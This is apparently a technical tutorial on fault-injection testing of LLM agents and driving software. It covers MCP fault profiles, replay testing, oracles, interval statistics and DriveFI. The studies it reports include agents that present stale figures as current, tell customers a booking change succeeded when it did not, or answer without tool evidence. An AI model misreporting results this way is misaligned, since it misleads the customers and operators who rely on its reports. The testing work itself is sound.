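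A fault's persistence determines when it fires. A permanent fault fires on every later call, a transient fault fires once, and an intermittent fault stays in place for a random number of calls and fires on some of them. The proxy generates its random choices from a number called a seed, so it makes the same decisions when given the same seed and the same sequence of tool calls. The agent may still make different calls, because the models in the study were not exactly repeatable.

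The shop's tester could use this proxy, but she would have to write most of her own operators. The explicit-error operator returns an error without contacting the server, so it would prevent the refund instead of hiding a successful one. Random word substitution cannot produce last year's policy, which reads normally. She also needs an operator that cuts replies short to produce the half policy, but Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy has none. MCP-Injector marks injected replies so that logging programs can recognise them. She should check that this marker never reaches the model's input, where it could reveal the test.

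### A fault profile from bug reports

Iannillo and colleagues used public bug reports to decide how often each fault should occur. In September 2025 they collected 1,774 repositories of MCP server code and downloaded up to 200 recent issues and proposed code changes from each. After merging linked items and removing duplicates, build problems and texts in other languages, they had 57,240 discussion threads. GPT-4o labelled each thread with the type of failure and its persistence. As a check, two researchers labelled 117 threads by hand. The reported agreement was 0.93 for type of failure and 0.80 for persistence, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

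Most threads (42,411) described no failure. After excluding these and the unclear cases, the researchers had 13,824 threads, and each fault's weight is its share of them. For example, 9,075 threads described a permanent explicit error, so the proxy draws this fault with a probability of 9,075/13,824, or 65.6%. Permanent faults make up 91.3% of the profile, intermittent faults 8.0% and transient faults 0.75%.

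These weights are not failure rates in operation, because bug reports do not record how many calls worked. People also report some faults far more readily than others. If a configuration mistake breaks a tool completely, users will report it within a day. A tool that times out once in a thousand calls may do so thousands of times without a single report, because the next attempt works. The 0.75% share for transient faults probably reflects these reporting habits more than the behaviour of the tools.

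The weights also depend on how researchers select and sort the reports. Owotogbe and colleagues started from the same 1,774 repositories, inspected 100 candidate items, and found that 80 were general programming problems unrelated to MCP. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) sorts 407 reports by cause instead of effect and finds that configuration and settings faults are the most common. Many of these might appear to an agent as explicit errors, so the findings are compatible, but a profile based on causes would look very different.

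Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this and call theirs a stress profile. They note that its shape resembles older data from 18 space missions, where 61.4% of 520 software faults were reliably reproducible. That comparison doesn't help much, because the older data also count faults rather than failures per hour of use.

*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports that only 76 of 179 remote servers listed in two public directories could be reached. In *Exposed by Design* (2026), 193 of 464 servers had become unreachable about three days after an earlier check. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) describes weekly availability checks over three months, which are more useful for estimating failure rates. Many of these servers are probably abandoned or temporary, though, and no serious business would depend on them. The shop can get a better figure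 from its own logs by dividing failed calls by all calls, although this will miss the silent faults.

### The 1,350 runs

Iannillo and colleagues tested the profile on 25 tasks, each using the tools of a single server. They ran every task with each combination of three agent frameworks, two models, three seeds and three conditions: no proxy, pass-through proxy, and proxy with faults. This gave 1,350 runs, 450 per condition. A language model scored the completed runs from 0 to 10. In the main analysis, fault-injected runs that crashed or hit a time or step limit scored 0.

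The average task-completion score fell by 4.85 points (95% confidence interval 4.48 to 5.22), from 8.08 with the pass-through proxy to 3.23 with faults. Unfinished runs explain little of the drop, because the score still fell from 8.26 to 3.53 among runs that finished in both conditions. Every combination of model and framework still completed 88% to 97% of its runs, so a tester who only counted how many runs finished would have missed most of the damage.

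However, the test was extremely harsh. Every fault in the profile applies to all tools, and a permanent fault fires on every call once the proxy draws it. Most of the faulty runs therefore had no properly working tool at any point. Switching tools could not help, so the agent could only answer from memory, guess or give up. Giving up honestly also scored badly. In one run with a map tool, the agent told the user that it couldn't search and offered to try another approach, but it received 0.0 on every criterion. The fall to 3.23 mainly shows that the tasks need tools. It is weak evidence of how an agent copes when one tool out of several fails.

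The two models were gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, open models from OpenAI with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. The table gives the share of runs they completed, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | 20b | 120b | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed with pass-through proxy | 99.1% (96.8 to 99.8) | 96.9% (93.7 to 98.5) | 2.2 |
| Completed with faults | 95.6% (92.0 to 97.6) | 91.1% (86.7 to 94.2) | 4.4 (−0.2 to 9.3) |
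| Fall due to faults, in points | 3.6 (0.5 to 7.2) | 5.8 (1.4 to 10.4) | 2.2 (−3.0 to 7.5) |

The larger model completed fewer runs, but half of the gap existed without any faults, and the rest could be chance. Nearly all of its unfinished runs hit the time limit, so slowness may be part of the explanation. Iannillo and colleagues also compared how much of its fault-free score each model kept. The estimated difference was −0.009, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.37, so either model could have a considerable advantage. The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is therefore too strong. The study found no benefit from size in two models of one family, neither of them close to today's strongest models.

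The three frameworks were OpenAI's Agents SDK, LangChain and the planner that comes with the MCP-Bench task collection. The planner draws up a new list of tool calls in every round, while the other two loop between the model and its tools until the model answers without calling a tool.

| Framework | Completed, pass-through (20b, 120b) | Completed with faults (20b, 120b) | Faults fired per run | Next step after a faulty call: other tool, same tool, no more calls |
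|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench planner | 100%, 100% | 95%, 91% | 8.6 | 68%, 21%, 11% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 97%, 95% | 95%, 88% | 1.8 | 33%, 18%, 49% |
| LangChain | 100%, 96% | 97%, 95% | 2.3 | 33%, 24%, 44% |

LangChain's score fell the least, by 4.26 points. The planner's score fell by 0.93 points more than LangChain's (interval 0.01 to 1.86), and the Agents SDK's by 0.84 points more (−0.08 to 1.77). Iannillo and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, which seems right. The planner also makes more tool calls and so encounters more faults, and the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of this exposure from the effect of how well a framework handles errors.

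In 55 of the 450 runs with faults switched on, no fault fired. The agent made no tool call in 29 of these runs, and in the other 26 the proxy had drawn an intermittent fault that never took effect. The 55 runs scored 6.93 on average, compared with 2.72 for the rest. In one, the agent did every unit conversion from memory and scored 9.3. Excluding the 55 runs increases the fall in score from 60% to 67%, but the sample then depends partly on the agent's own behaviour.

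According to the log, intermittent faults also hardly occurred. Iannillo and colleagues had planned a schedule in which a tool switches between healthy and faulty phases. If *a* is the chance per call that a healthy tool becomes faulty, and *d* the chance that a faulty tool recovers, the tool is faulty for *a*/(*a* + *d*) of its calls. They set *d* to 0.3 by hand and chose *a* to match the bug reports. Delays had 51 intermittent and 157 permanent reports, so *a* = 0.3 × 51/157 = 0.0975, and an intermittently slow tool should delay about 25% of its calls.

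The released program uses the same numbers differently. After drawing an intermittent fault, it fires it on each call with probability *a* and drops it after 4.3 calls on average. A delay therefore fires about 0.42 times per episode, and an explicit error, with *a* = 0.0221, about 0.1 times. Intermittent faults had 8% of the weight in the profile but made up 6 of the 1,905 faults that fired. Permanent incorrect output rose from 12.5% of the weight to 28.9% of fired faults because agents kept calling tools whose wrong answers looked like successes. Testers should therefore publish the faults that fired alongside the profile.

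### AgentCheck

MCP-Injector shows how an agent performs under a mixture of faults, but it is less suited to explaining a single failure. If the tools are live, a price or search result may change between runs, and the tester could mistake the effect of that change for an effect of the fault. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) reduces this problem by holding every tool response constant except one.

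Their program first runs the agent with its real tools and stores each response with the tool's name, the arguments and the position of the call. It then runs the agent again on the same task, answering matching calls with the stored responses but giving one chosen call a faulty response. If the agent reacts with a call it did not make the first time, the program has no stored response and sends the call to the real tool. In an optional third run, the tester repeats the fault with a safeguard in place, such as a wrapper that retries failed calls.

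AgentCheck comes with 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. Four types are execution faults such as timeouts, four are silent data faults such as stale or contradictory values, and four are attacks. The five agents that Mazumder and Lia tested passed between 77 and 105 scenarios, and all did worst on the silent data faults. In one scenario, a user asks for India's current population, and the injected response gives the figure from the 2011 census and includes the year. Three agents presented the figure as current.

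Replay does not hold the model's own choices fixed. Mazumder and Lia ran their models at the least random setting and got the same verdicts when they repeated 36 scenarios. Even so, their weakest agent passed five of ten permission-error scenarios when they compared agents, but three of ten in the baseline run without safeguards that they used for testing fixes. Some variation evidently remains, and measuring it would take more than one run per scenario.

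The retry wrapper shows why a fault specification should include persistence. It raised that agent's passes from three to ten out of ten for both timeouts and permission errors. But AgentCheck changes only one call, so the second attempt reaches a working tool. A real permission error usually lasts until someone changes the agent's access rights, so retrying would not help. The same wrapper would probably show no benefit with MCP-Injector's permanent faults. Mazumder and Lia warn that a confirmed fix covers only one fault in one scenario.

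Replay also fails to reproduce tools' side effects. Suppose the shop's tester uses it for the false timeout and resets the payment ledger after the recorded run. In the second run, the agent orders the refund and receives the timeout, but no money moves because the call never reaches the payment system. The agent then wrongly orders the refund again. This call is new, so it goes to the real tool, which issues the refund. The ledger shows one refund, and the agent passes a test it should have failed. For tools that change something, the tester should work on a test copy of the ledger, let the first payment go through, and only then replace the confirmation with a timeout.

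## Designing the runs and measuring the response

With a test copy of the payment ledger in place, the shop's tester can run the false timeout properly. On her first attempt, the agent pays once and tells the customer that the refund is on its way. The agent may handle lost confirmations well. But the timeout may never have reached the model, or the agent may have assumed that the payment went through and been lucky. One run cannot separate these explanations, so she follows a fixed procedure:

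1. Write down the expected response.
2. Run the task without the injector.
3. Run it with the injector connected but injecting nothing.
4. Inject the fault.
5. Check that the fault became active.
6. Score the run with the oracle.
7. Repeat, with the same request and with others.

The expected response should cover every acceptable ending. After the timeout, the agent may look up the payment and confirm it, or say that it cannot confirm the refund and pass the case to staff. If the tester decides which endings are acceptable only after reading the transcripts, she will tend to accept whatever the agent did.

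### Baselines and activation

Iannillo and colleagues included both controls because steps 2 and 3 show how often the agent fails without injected faults and whether the injector itself causes failures. In 27 of their 450 runs with faults switched on, the agent gave a plausible answer with no evidence from its tools. The rule that flagged these answers also flagged 21 of the 450 pass-through runs and 16 of the 450 runs without a proxy, so the faults may not have caused most of the 27.

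One clean run per task is a weak baseline. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) feeds false facts to shopping and airline agents, and injects a fault only after the agent has solved the same task without one. This avoids wasting runs on tasks that are too hard for the agent. However, an agent that solves a task 60% of the time may pass the clean run and then fail the faulty one for unrelated reasons. The filter also gives each agent a different set of tasks. The five agents each qualified for between 18 and 22 of the 30 cases involving a wrong product option. Relying on a single clean run does little harm in *SSCBench*, because it measures whether the agent relies on one particular false value, which the agent would rarely do unless someone supplied it. A tester who measures task failure needs several clean runs of each task. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*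 (2026), which studies the effect of flipping two bits in one of a model's weights, uses 8 to 13 clean runs and 15 to 25 faulty ones for each of 218 tasks.

The injector should log each activation in a place that neither the agent nor the oracle can read. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect faults in agents, the injector writes the type and location of each fault to a separate record that the detector never sees. Without such a log, experiments can become useless. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), Xu tested how the software that carries out an agent's tool calls handles crashes and lost responses. In 500 trials on each of two operating systems, Xu could not confirm that the response had been lost or delayed, so these trials counted as unknown. Xu then added receipts to the injector and ran a separate set of trials. He and colleagues confirmed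 activation in 1,189 of 1,191 runs.

### Five outcomes to record

A single pass or fail hides too much. The tester should answer five questions about every run, because the answers can differ.

| Outcome | Question in the timeout test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Did the customer get exactly one refund? | Payment ledger |
| Safe stop | If the agent gave up, did it leave the money in order and alert staff? | Ledger, staff queue |
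| Honest reporting | Did the agent say that it had received no confirmation? | Chat |
| Recovery | Did it find the completed payment and carry on correctly? | Tool log, ledger |
| Harm | Did the shop pay twice, or did the customer act on a false statement? | Ledger, chat, later contacts |

In the tester's first run, the agent completed the task but never mentioned the timeout. If it also leaves out the timeout when the payment has really failed, the customer will wait for money that won't arrive.

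Xu's results show that a test that counts only duplicate actions can miss actions left unresolved. The full version of the software gives every action a fixed identifier, which the receiving system uses to reject repeats. After a crash, the software also queries that system to check whether the action took place. Xu switched off only this last check and crashed the software just after the action. No action happened twice, but in all 100 trials the software could not determine whether the action had happened. In another test, Xu made the software fail to save its evidence of a completed action. The full version again produced no duplicates, but it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved because it does not mark an action as complete without evidence.

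Recovery is the hardest of the five to define. He and colleagues separate preventing the error, later withdrawing a false statement, and repairing what the error changed. In one of their tests, an airline's booking tool reports a change as successful without making it, which the agent can discover by reading the booking again. In 17 runs, the agent saw the unchanged booking before it first repeated the false claim, and in 14 of these it still stood by the claim at the end. In another 27 runs, it saw the booking only after repeating the claim, and in 26 of these it no longer stood by the claim at the end. A score based on the agent's last message would favour the second group, even though the agent had already given the customer false information in all 27 runs and withdrawing the claim doesn't change the flight.

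The tester also has to decide how long to watch each run. Arlat and colleagues point out that a system that hasn't responded by the end of the observation period may be about to respond or may never respond. Counting all such runs as uncovered makes the coverage estimate too low, and they suggest preliminary experiments to set the period. In the shop example, a nightly accounts check is meant to catch the injected false success message, so a tester who stopped at the end of the chat would fail every run. Stopping too early can also make the system look safer than it is, because the tester would miss harm that happens later, such as a second refund that goes out an hour after she last checks the ledger.

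### Choosing an oracle

The final state of the system is usually the best thing to check first. A program can compare the ledger with the expected result at no cost and get the same answer every time. Xu recorded actions in the receiving system, separately from the log of the software under test, so a mistake in that log could not hide a duplicate. The final state can still miss some errors, such as when Xu's software updated a support ticket twice with the same text. The ticket looked correct, and only a count of the operations revealed the repeat. A ledger also doesn't record what the agent told the customer.

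Rule checks search the log of messages and tool calls for patterns, such as a reply in the wrong format or two refunds without a lookup in between. They also take little compute, but they may detect the injected fault instead of the agent's response to it. He et al. compared several automatic methods with human labels on 120 faulty runs. The agent had relied on the false fact in 88 of them. A format checker found none of the 88, because the false values were well formed. Rules derived from clean database records found 84% of the 88 and raised no alarm on 40 clean runs, but they also flagged 29 of the 32 faulty runs in which the agent had not relied on the false fact.

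Human reviewers can judge meaning, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. He and colleagues had three people label each of the 120 runs without knowing which model had produced it or how it had been labeled automatically. A fourth person settled every disagreement, even when two of the three agreed. The reviewers' agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.97 on whether the agent had relied on the false fact and 0.81 on whether the run contained an identifiable first use of the affected fact. In the 115 runs where all three found a first use, they chose the same step 114 times.

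Using a language model as a judge costs far less, and it can read the whole chat, but it is easy to overrate. Given only the run and general background, He and colleagues' judge found 56% of the runs in which the agent relied on the false fact. When the judge was also given a description of the injected fault, it found 83%, and its F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of flagged runs that are true cases, rose from 0.64 to 0.82. Yet because 88 of the 120 runs were true cases, a judge that always answered "yes" would have scored 0.85. Of the 32 runs in which the agent had not relied on the false fact, the judge with the fault description flagged 16 and gave no verdict on 12. It apparently had trouble distinguishing runs in which the agent relied on the false fact from runs that merely contained it.

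The errors are also uneven. In a study by He and colleagues, an adapted version of AgentRx, a program that uses a language model to diagnose failed runs, found 93% of the true cases when contradicting evidence had arrived in time, but only 9% when none appeared during the run. With this oracle, an agent that never checks anything would look safer than one that does. Mazumder and Lia warn that their own judge may raise too many alarms, so they treat its count of spreading faults as an upper bound. Iannillo and colleagues had their judge score every run five times with the criteria in random order and used the median, which reduces random variation but not any consistent bias.

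For the shop, testers should use the ledger to determine whether there was a double refund. A model can flag chats that contain false statements if people have labelled a sample first. The sample must include runs in which the fault was active and the agent behaved well, since the judge in He and colleagues' study did worst on such runs.

### Pairs, seeds and repeated tasks

Some requests are harder than others, with or without a fault. The tester can remove much of this variation by pairing runs: the same request, the same starting data and the same random seed, once with the fault and once with the injector passing everything through. Suppose she does this for 100 different requests:

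| | Passes with fault | Fails with fault |
|---|---|---|
| Passes without fault | 70 | 18 |
| Fails without fault | 4 | 8 |

The pass rate falls 14 points, from 88% to 74%. Only the 22 pairs with different results affect the drop. Its 95% interval is about 5 to 23 points, and would be 3 to 25 if she ignored the pairing. Four requests passed only with the fault, a reminder that the model's choices vary anyway.

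Because a seed usually does not fix the model's choices, the tester should repeat each pair with several seeds and treat the results as samples. Events can unfold differently even when the same case is repeated. He et al. ran three of their agents up to three times per case and noted whether the evidence against the false fact appeared before the agent first used the affected fact, afterwards, or never. This timing category changed between repetitions in 11 of 89 combinations of agent and case.

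Repeated runs of one request are not independent. If a customer's wording leads the agent to pay twice, the same wording will probably do so again on the next run. A tester who runs that request ten times learns a lot about it but very little about other requests.

Xu's study is an extreme example of trials that are not independent. Xu recorded 7,513 trials on each operating system, but all of them reuse 96 model responses to 24 invented cases. In the trials with lost or delayed responses, each of the three simpler versions of the software repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, and the full version in none. If the trials were independent, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance would be about 8 × 10⁻²⁰. When the trials are grouped by case, the full version did better in eight of 12 cases and tied in the other four. The probability is then 0.0078, or about 0.10 after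 correcting for 13 comparisons. Xu chose this grouping after seeing the results and presents it only as an illustration.

The difference is almost certainly real, because the identifiers explain it, but the 66% figure depends on the choice of tasks. The simpler versions repeated every alert and every ticket update, but never a change to a case's status, because the receiving system first checks the old status and rejects the second attempt. The rate would have been lower if more of the tasks had involved status changes.

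### Rates and intervals

Suppose the tester finds 12 harmful outcomes in 150 activated runs. The rate *p* is 12/150, or 8%. For the range of true rates compatible with this result, the Wilson interval is a good choice because it works well for small rates:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.08 and *n* = 150, the interval runs from 4.6% to 13.5%. The tester should include this interval when reporting that the agent causes harm "in 8% of cases".

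The formula assumes independent runs. If the 150 runs are ten repetitions of each of 15 requests, the effective number is smaller. A common approximation divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of repetitions and *r* measures how similar the results for one request are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always identical). With *m* = 10 and *r* = 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 150 runs are equivalent to about 27 independent runs, and the interval widens to roughly 2% to 24%. Running 150 different requests once each would have kept the narrower interval with the same number of runs.

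Another solution is the cluster bootstrap, which draws whole requests at random, with all their runs, recalculates the rate, and repeats this many times to see how much the rate varies. The study by He and colleagues used 2,000 draws wherever several runs shared a customer, order item or booking, and Wilson intervals elsewhere. The bootstrap fails when every result is the same, because every draw then gives the same rate. This produces a zero-width interval in one of Xu's comparisons, and Xu warns against reading it as perfect precision.

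If 300 independent runs produce no harmful outcomes, the upper bound on the true rate of harm is about 1% at 95% confidence. At a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. With no harmful outcomes, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. The bound applies only to faults and requests like those in the test, which limits its use in a safety case.

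### Coverage depends on the fault mix

Suppose the shop's agent safely handles 99% of explicit faults but only 40% of silent ones. If the test uses equal numbers of both, overall coverage is 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 40% = 69.5%. With 90% explicit faults and 10% silent ones, it is 93.1%. Coverage changes even though the agent is the same, so a coverage figure means little without the fault mix.

The workload also affects the results. In *Considering Workload Input Variations in Error Coverage Estimation*, Folkesson and Karlsson injected faults into a microprocessor and found that changing only the program's input could shift the estimated share of undetected errors by more than five percentage points. For an agent, the equivalent input is the set of customer requests, which can probably vary even more.

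Stratified estimation deals with the mix directly. The tester divides the faults into classes, or strata, and measures the coverage of each. She then multiplies each result by that class's share of faults in operation and adds the products. She can choose the number of runs per class freely, since the weights correct for it afterwards. Assume that the 90:10 mix is right and that she can afford 300 runs:

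| How she divides the runs | 95% margin, overall coverage | 95% interval, silent faults |
|---|---|---|
| Draws each fault at random from the mix and pools the results | ±2.9 points | about 25% to 58% |
| Fixes 270 explicit and 30 silent | ±2.1 points | 25% to 58% |
| Fixes 150 of each | ±1.6 points | 33% to 48% |

Equal numbers of runs with silent and explicit faults give the most precise result here, although silent faults make up only a tenth of the mix. Nearly all explicit faults have the same outcome, so more runs with them add little information.

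*On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations* (Powell, Cukier and Arlat, 1996) studies this approach for systems that handle nearly all faults. The margins in the table rest on a normal approximation, which treats the estimates as following a bell curve. At 99% coverage, 150 explicit faults produce only one or two failures, too few for the approximation to hold. *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999) examines when the approximation is valid and develops alternatives. Some use exact confidence regions, and others use Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior assumption about coverage. Only one of the three statistics considered for confidence regions was practical to compute, and it often gave more conservative results than the other two.

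Better statistics cannot supply the weights. If the tester takes them from bug reports, silent faults will get too little weight, because people report the faults they notice. If she has no reliable source, she should publish the coverage of each fault class so that readers can apply their own weights. An average is the wrong measure for malicious faults, because an attacker who can choose will send only silent faults, for which the shop's coverage is 40%.

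### ReliabilityBench

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) measures how an agent's success changes with repetition, rephrasing and fault rate together. *R*(*k*, ε, λ) is the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of *k* runs when the tester rewords the request to degree ε and injects faults at level λ. Two agents with the same 90% pass rate can score differently on this measure. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each run of every task would pass eight runs in a row on only 43% of tasks. An agent that always passes nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth would still score 90% over eight runs.

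Gupta's first level of rewording swaps synonyms and date formats, and the second adds irrelevant details, paraphrases and mid-task corrections. At the level tested, the injector makes 17.5% of tool calls fail through timeouts, rate limits (refusals because of too many requests), incomplete replies, changed data formats or stale data. The oracle checks the final state, for example whether the right passenger has a confirmed seat on the right flight.

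The experiment used 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, with two runs per condition. It compared two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are both now several generations old. It also compared the ReAct agent design, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, with Reflexion, which also has the model reflect on its failures. The experiment totaled 1,280 runs, including 320 for a comparison of fault types.

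Rewording lowered Gemini's pass rate from 96.9% (155 of 160 runs) with the original wording to 88.1% (141 of 160) at the second level. Injecting faults lowered ReAct's pass rate by 7.5 percentage points and Reflexion's by 10.

Most of the other differences are too small to support Gupta's conclusions. Rate limits appear to be the most damaging fault type, with a pass rate of 93.75% against 96.25% for mixed faults. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the gap is two runs. The Wilson intervals overlap (86% to 97% and 90% to 99%), even treating repeated runs of the same 20 tasks as independent. Gupta also concludes that simpler agents are more robust, but ReAct leads Reflexion by only one run in 80 with the original wording and by three at the second level of rewording. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, which is more suggestive, but the intervals (67% to 90% and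 54% to 78%) still overlap.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Gupta gives 96.88% both as the pass rate for all runs with the original wording and as the share of run pairs in which both runs passed when there was no rewording and no faults. The second condition has only 40 pairs for Gemini, and no whole number of pairs out of 40 equals 96.88%.

The pass rates under faults also include many runs in which no fault occurred. ReAct made an average of 2.1 tool calls in a scheduling task and 5.4 in a travel task. If each call has a 17.5% chance of failing, about two-thirds of the scheduling runs and a third of the travel runs would encounter no fault. Part of the difference in pass rates between these tasks is therefore due to how often runs encountered faults, and the results would be easier to interpret if Gupta had reported the runs with faults separately.

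Gupta suggests that studying rare failures may take more than 10,000 runs. The model fees for the whole experiment were less than $10, so many more runs would have been affordable, but repeating the same 20 tasks would add little. The benchmark mainly needs more tasks, each with its own check of the final state.

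## Corrupting perception in driving systems

Testers of driving software can build an oracle more easily than the shop's tester could, because a simulator holds the true position of every object and a program can measure how close the car came to each one. The simulator can also replay the same traffic thousands of times. Researchers have used these abilities to inject large numbers of faults and have a program pick out the dangerous ones.

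### From sensors to steering

Most self-driving software works in stages. Cameras, radar and LiDAR (which measures distances with laser pulses) supply raw data. Perception software finds the objects in each sensor's data, merges the results and tracks every object from one frame to the next. It outputs a list of nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians, with a class, position, size and speed for each. Prediction software estimates where these objects will go, a planner chooses a path that avoids them, and a controller turns the path into throttle, brake and steering commands. The cycle repeats with new sensor data several times a second or more.

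The object list is a convenient injection point because it is short and readable, and the planner depends on it. A tester can corrupt it in several ways:

- delete a pedestrian (a missed object)
- add a car that does not exist (an invented object, or phantom)
- move a cyclist two metres to the left (a wrong position)
- relabel a pedestrian as a vehicle (a wrong class)
- deliver the list half a second late (a delay).

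All of these faults are silent. Even the late list looks normal, although a car at 50 km/h has moved 7 metres during the delay.

The effect of a perception fault depends heavily on when it occurs. Deleting a pedestrian from the perception output may kill her if she has just stepped off the kerb, but changes nothing if she is standing behind the car. Hazard analysis can identify late braking as an unsafe control action, but it cannot identify which of several thousand frames are the ones where a missing pedestrian would cause it.

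### Perception error models

A tester who deletes objects at will may create errors that no real perception system makes. A perception error model is meant to prevent this by taking the true object list from the simulator and returning the list that a particular set of sensors and software might have produced. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposed using such models in place of real perception in simulation. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) gave a general definition and a way to learn the model from recorded drives. If *W* is the true world and *E* the perception error, the model returns *W* + *E*, and the planner responds to this output. The simulator does not have to produce camera images or laser returns, which saves a great deal of computing.

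For each object, the model first uses a two-state Markov chain to determine whether perception detects it, with a probability that depends on whether perception detected it in the previous frame. If perception detects the object, the model draws an error in distance and direction from a normal distribution. The parameters depend on the object's visibility and its place in a grid around the car, with sectors of 30 degrees and rings 10 metres wide.

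The Markov chain matters because a detection rate does not show how the misses are spread over time. Suppose perception runs ten times a second and detects a pedestrian in 90% of frames. If it misses her with probability 0.1 after a frame in which it detected her, and detects her with probability 0.9 after a frame in which it missed her, a gap lasts 1.1 frames on average. If the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.09, the detection rate is still 90%, but the average gap is 11 frames, or 1.1 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 15 metres in that time.

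To fit the model, Piazzoni and colleagues ran the perception software from Apollo, an open-source driving system by the Chinese company Baidu, on 1,000 recorded scenes of 20 seconds each. They compared its output with the annotated objects and built one model for a front camera, one for LiDAR, and one for camera, LiDAR and radar together. They then ran Apollo in a simulator with each model, 500 times in each of three scenarios.

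In the first scenario, a pedestrian walks into the road. The car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs with the camera model, and in none with the other two sensor setups. All three detected the pedestrian about equally often, so comparing detection rates alone would not have shown this difference. The camera model's position errors were so large that the planner did not predict the collision.

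These figures describe one version of Apollo with one set of sensors, and their accuracy depends on that of the perception error model. Piazzoni and colleagues consider such a model valid if the car behaves as it would with the real perception system, and they acknowledge that checking this properly would require tests with a physical vehicle. Their model starts from real objects, so it never produces detections of objects that aren't there. It also handles each object separately, so it poorly represents conditions such as low sun, which can hide everything ahead at once.

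### DriveFI

A perception error model, like a fault profile, samples errors about as often as they occur, and most of them do no harm. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) searched for the few that do. Their injector, DriveFI, can corrupt the graphics processor or the variables that pass between software modules. They used it on Apollo and on NVIDIA's driving system, DriveAV, and counted a run as hazardous if the car came within a metre of the nearest object in its path or strayed more than 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane.

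The first experiments used random faults. None of 5,000 random injections, which took several weeks, caused a hazard. In 2,400 runs with bit flips in the graphics processor, 1.9% of the faults changed a throttle, brake or steering command, and 7.35% made the software crash or hang, failures that a backup system would be expected to handle.

Jha and colleagues give three reasons why the driving systems masked so many faults. First, new sensor data soon replace a wrong value, often before it can affect the car's motion. Second, the systems smooth out errors. A Kalman filter limits the influence of a single wild value by blending each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones, and the controller avoids sudden changes in its commands. Third, most moments in traffic are not dangerous, so the car has room to correct a mistake.

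DriveAV also has a neural network that detects free road space. It can keep the car safe when an obstacle has disappeared from the object list.

Masking becomes less reliable when faults persist. Jha and colleagues also kept selected faults active for 10 to 100 consecutive frames, and a few of these caused hazards. In one run, DriveAV cancelled out 30 frames of excessive throttle by braking afterwards, but in a run with Apollo, 30 frames of excessive throttle came so late that the car could not stop in time.

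**Safety potential.** To find single-frame faults that the car could not correct, Jha and colleagues needed a measure of how much room it had. They define the safety potential as

δ = *d*<sub>safe</sub> − *d*<sub>stop</sub>

where *d*<sub>safe</sub> is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and *d*<sub>stop</sub> is the distance it needs to stop at the highest comfortable deceleration. The car is safe while δ is positive, both along the road and sideways. A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it.

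In one example, the car is accelerating on a motorway at 33.5 metres per second (about 120 km/h). The throttle command is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and δ is 20 metres. Another vehicle then moves into the lane ahead, which shortens *d*<sub>safe</sub> and reduces δ to 2 metres. At this moment, DriveFI changes the throttle command to 0.6. The car speeds up, δ falls below zero, and braking can no longer prevent a crash.

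A rough calculation shows why the timing matters. On a straight road, *d*<sub>stop</sub> is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration. If *a* is 5 m/s², the car needs 112.2 metres to stop from 33.5 m/s and 114.2 metres from 33.8 m/s, so gaining 0.3 m/s uses up the whole margin of 2 metres. A few seconds earlier, when the margin was 20 metres, the car could have gained almost 2.9 m/s before δ reached zero, which would have given the software many frames in which to brake.

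**The Bayesian network.** DriveFI uses a Bayesian network to predict the effect of each fault without simulating it. This is a diagram in which each variable's probability distribution depends on the variables with arrows pointing to it. The variables include the car's model of its surroundings, its speed and heading, and its commands. The arrows follow the flow of data through the driving software, and the network covers three successive time steps. Jha and colleagues trained it on simulated runs with and without random faults.

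DriveFI has to model the fault as an intervention, not an observation. An observed throttle command of 0.6 would suggest that the road ahead was probably clear, because that is when the planner accelerates. But here the injector set the command, so it is not evidence about the road. DriveFI therefore fixes the throttle at 0.6 and removes the arrows that lead into it, while keeping those that lead out. Causality researchers write this operation as do(*f*), where *f* is the fault. The network then estimates the car's speed in the next step, with the vehicle ahead left where it was.

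The whole search has four steps:

1. Simulate the scenario once without faults and record all the variables.
2. For every frame and every type of fault, use the network to estimate the car's motion in the next step.
3. Calculate δ from this estimate, and keep the fault if δ is no longer positive.
4. Inject the remaining faults into the full simulation, one at a time.

**Results.** Jha and colleagues defined 41 types of single-frame fault, such as full throttle or a vanished obstacle. An Apollo scenario has 2,400 frames, which gives 98,400 candidate faults. Testing them all would take 615 days at nine minutes per simulation. The Bayesian network searched three Apollo scenarios in less than four hours and selected 561 faults. In simulation, 460 of these (82%) caused hazards, nearly all of which were accidents involving a pedestrian.

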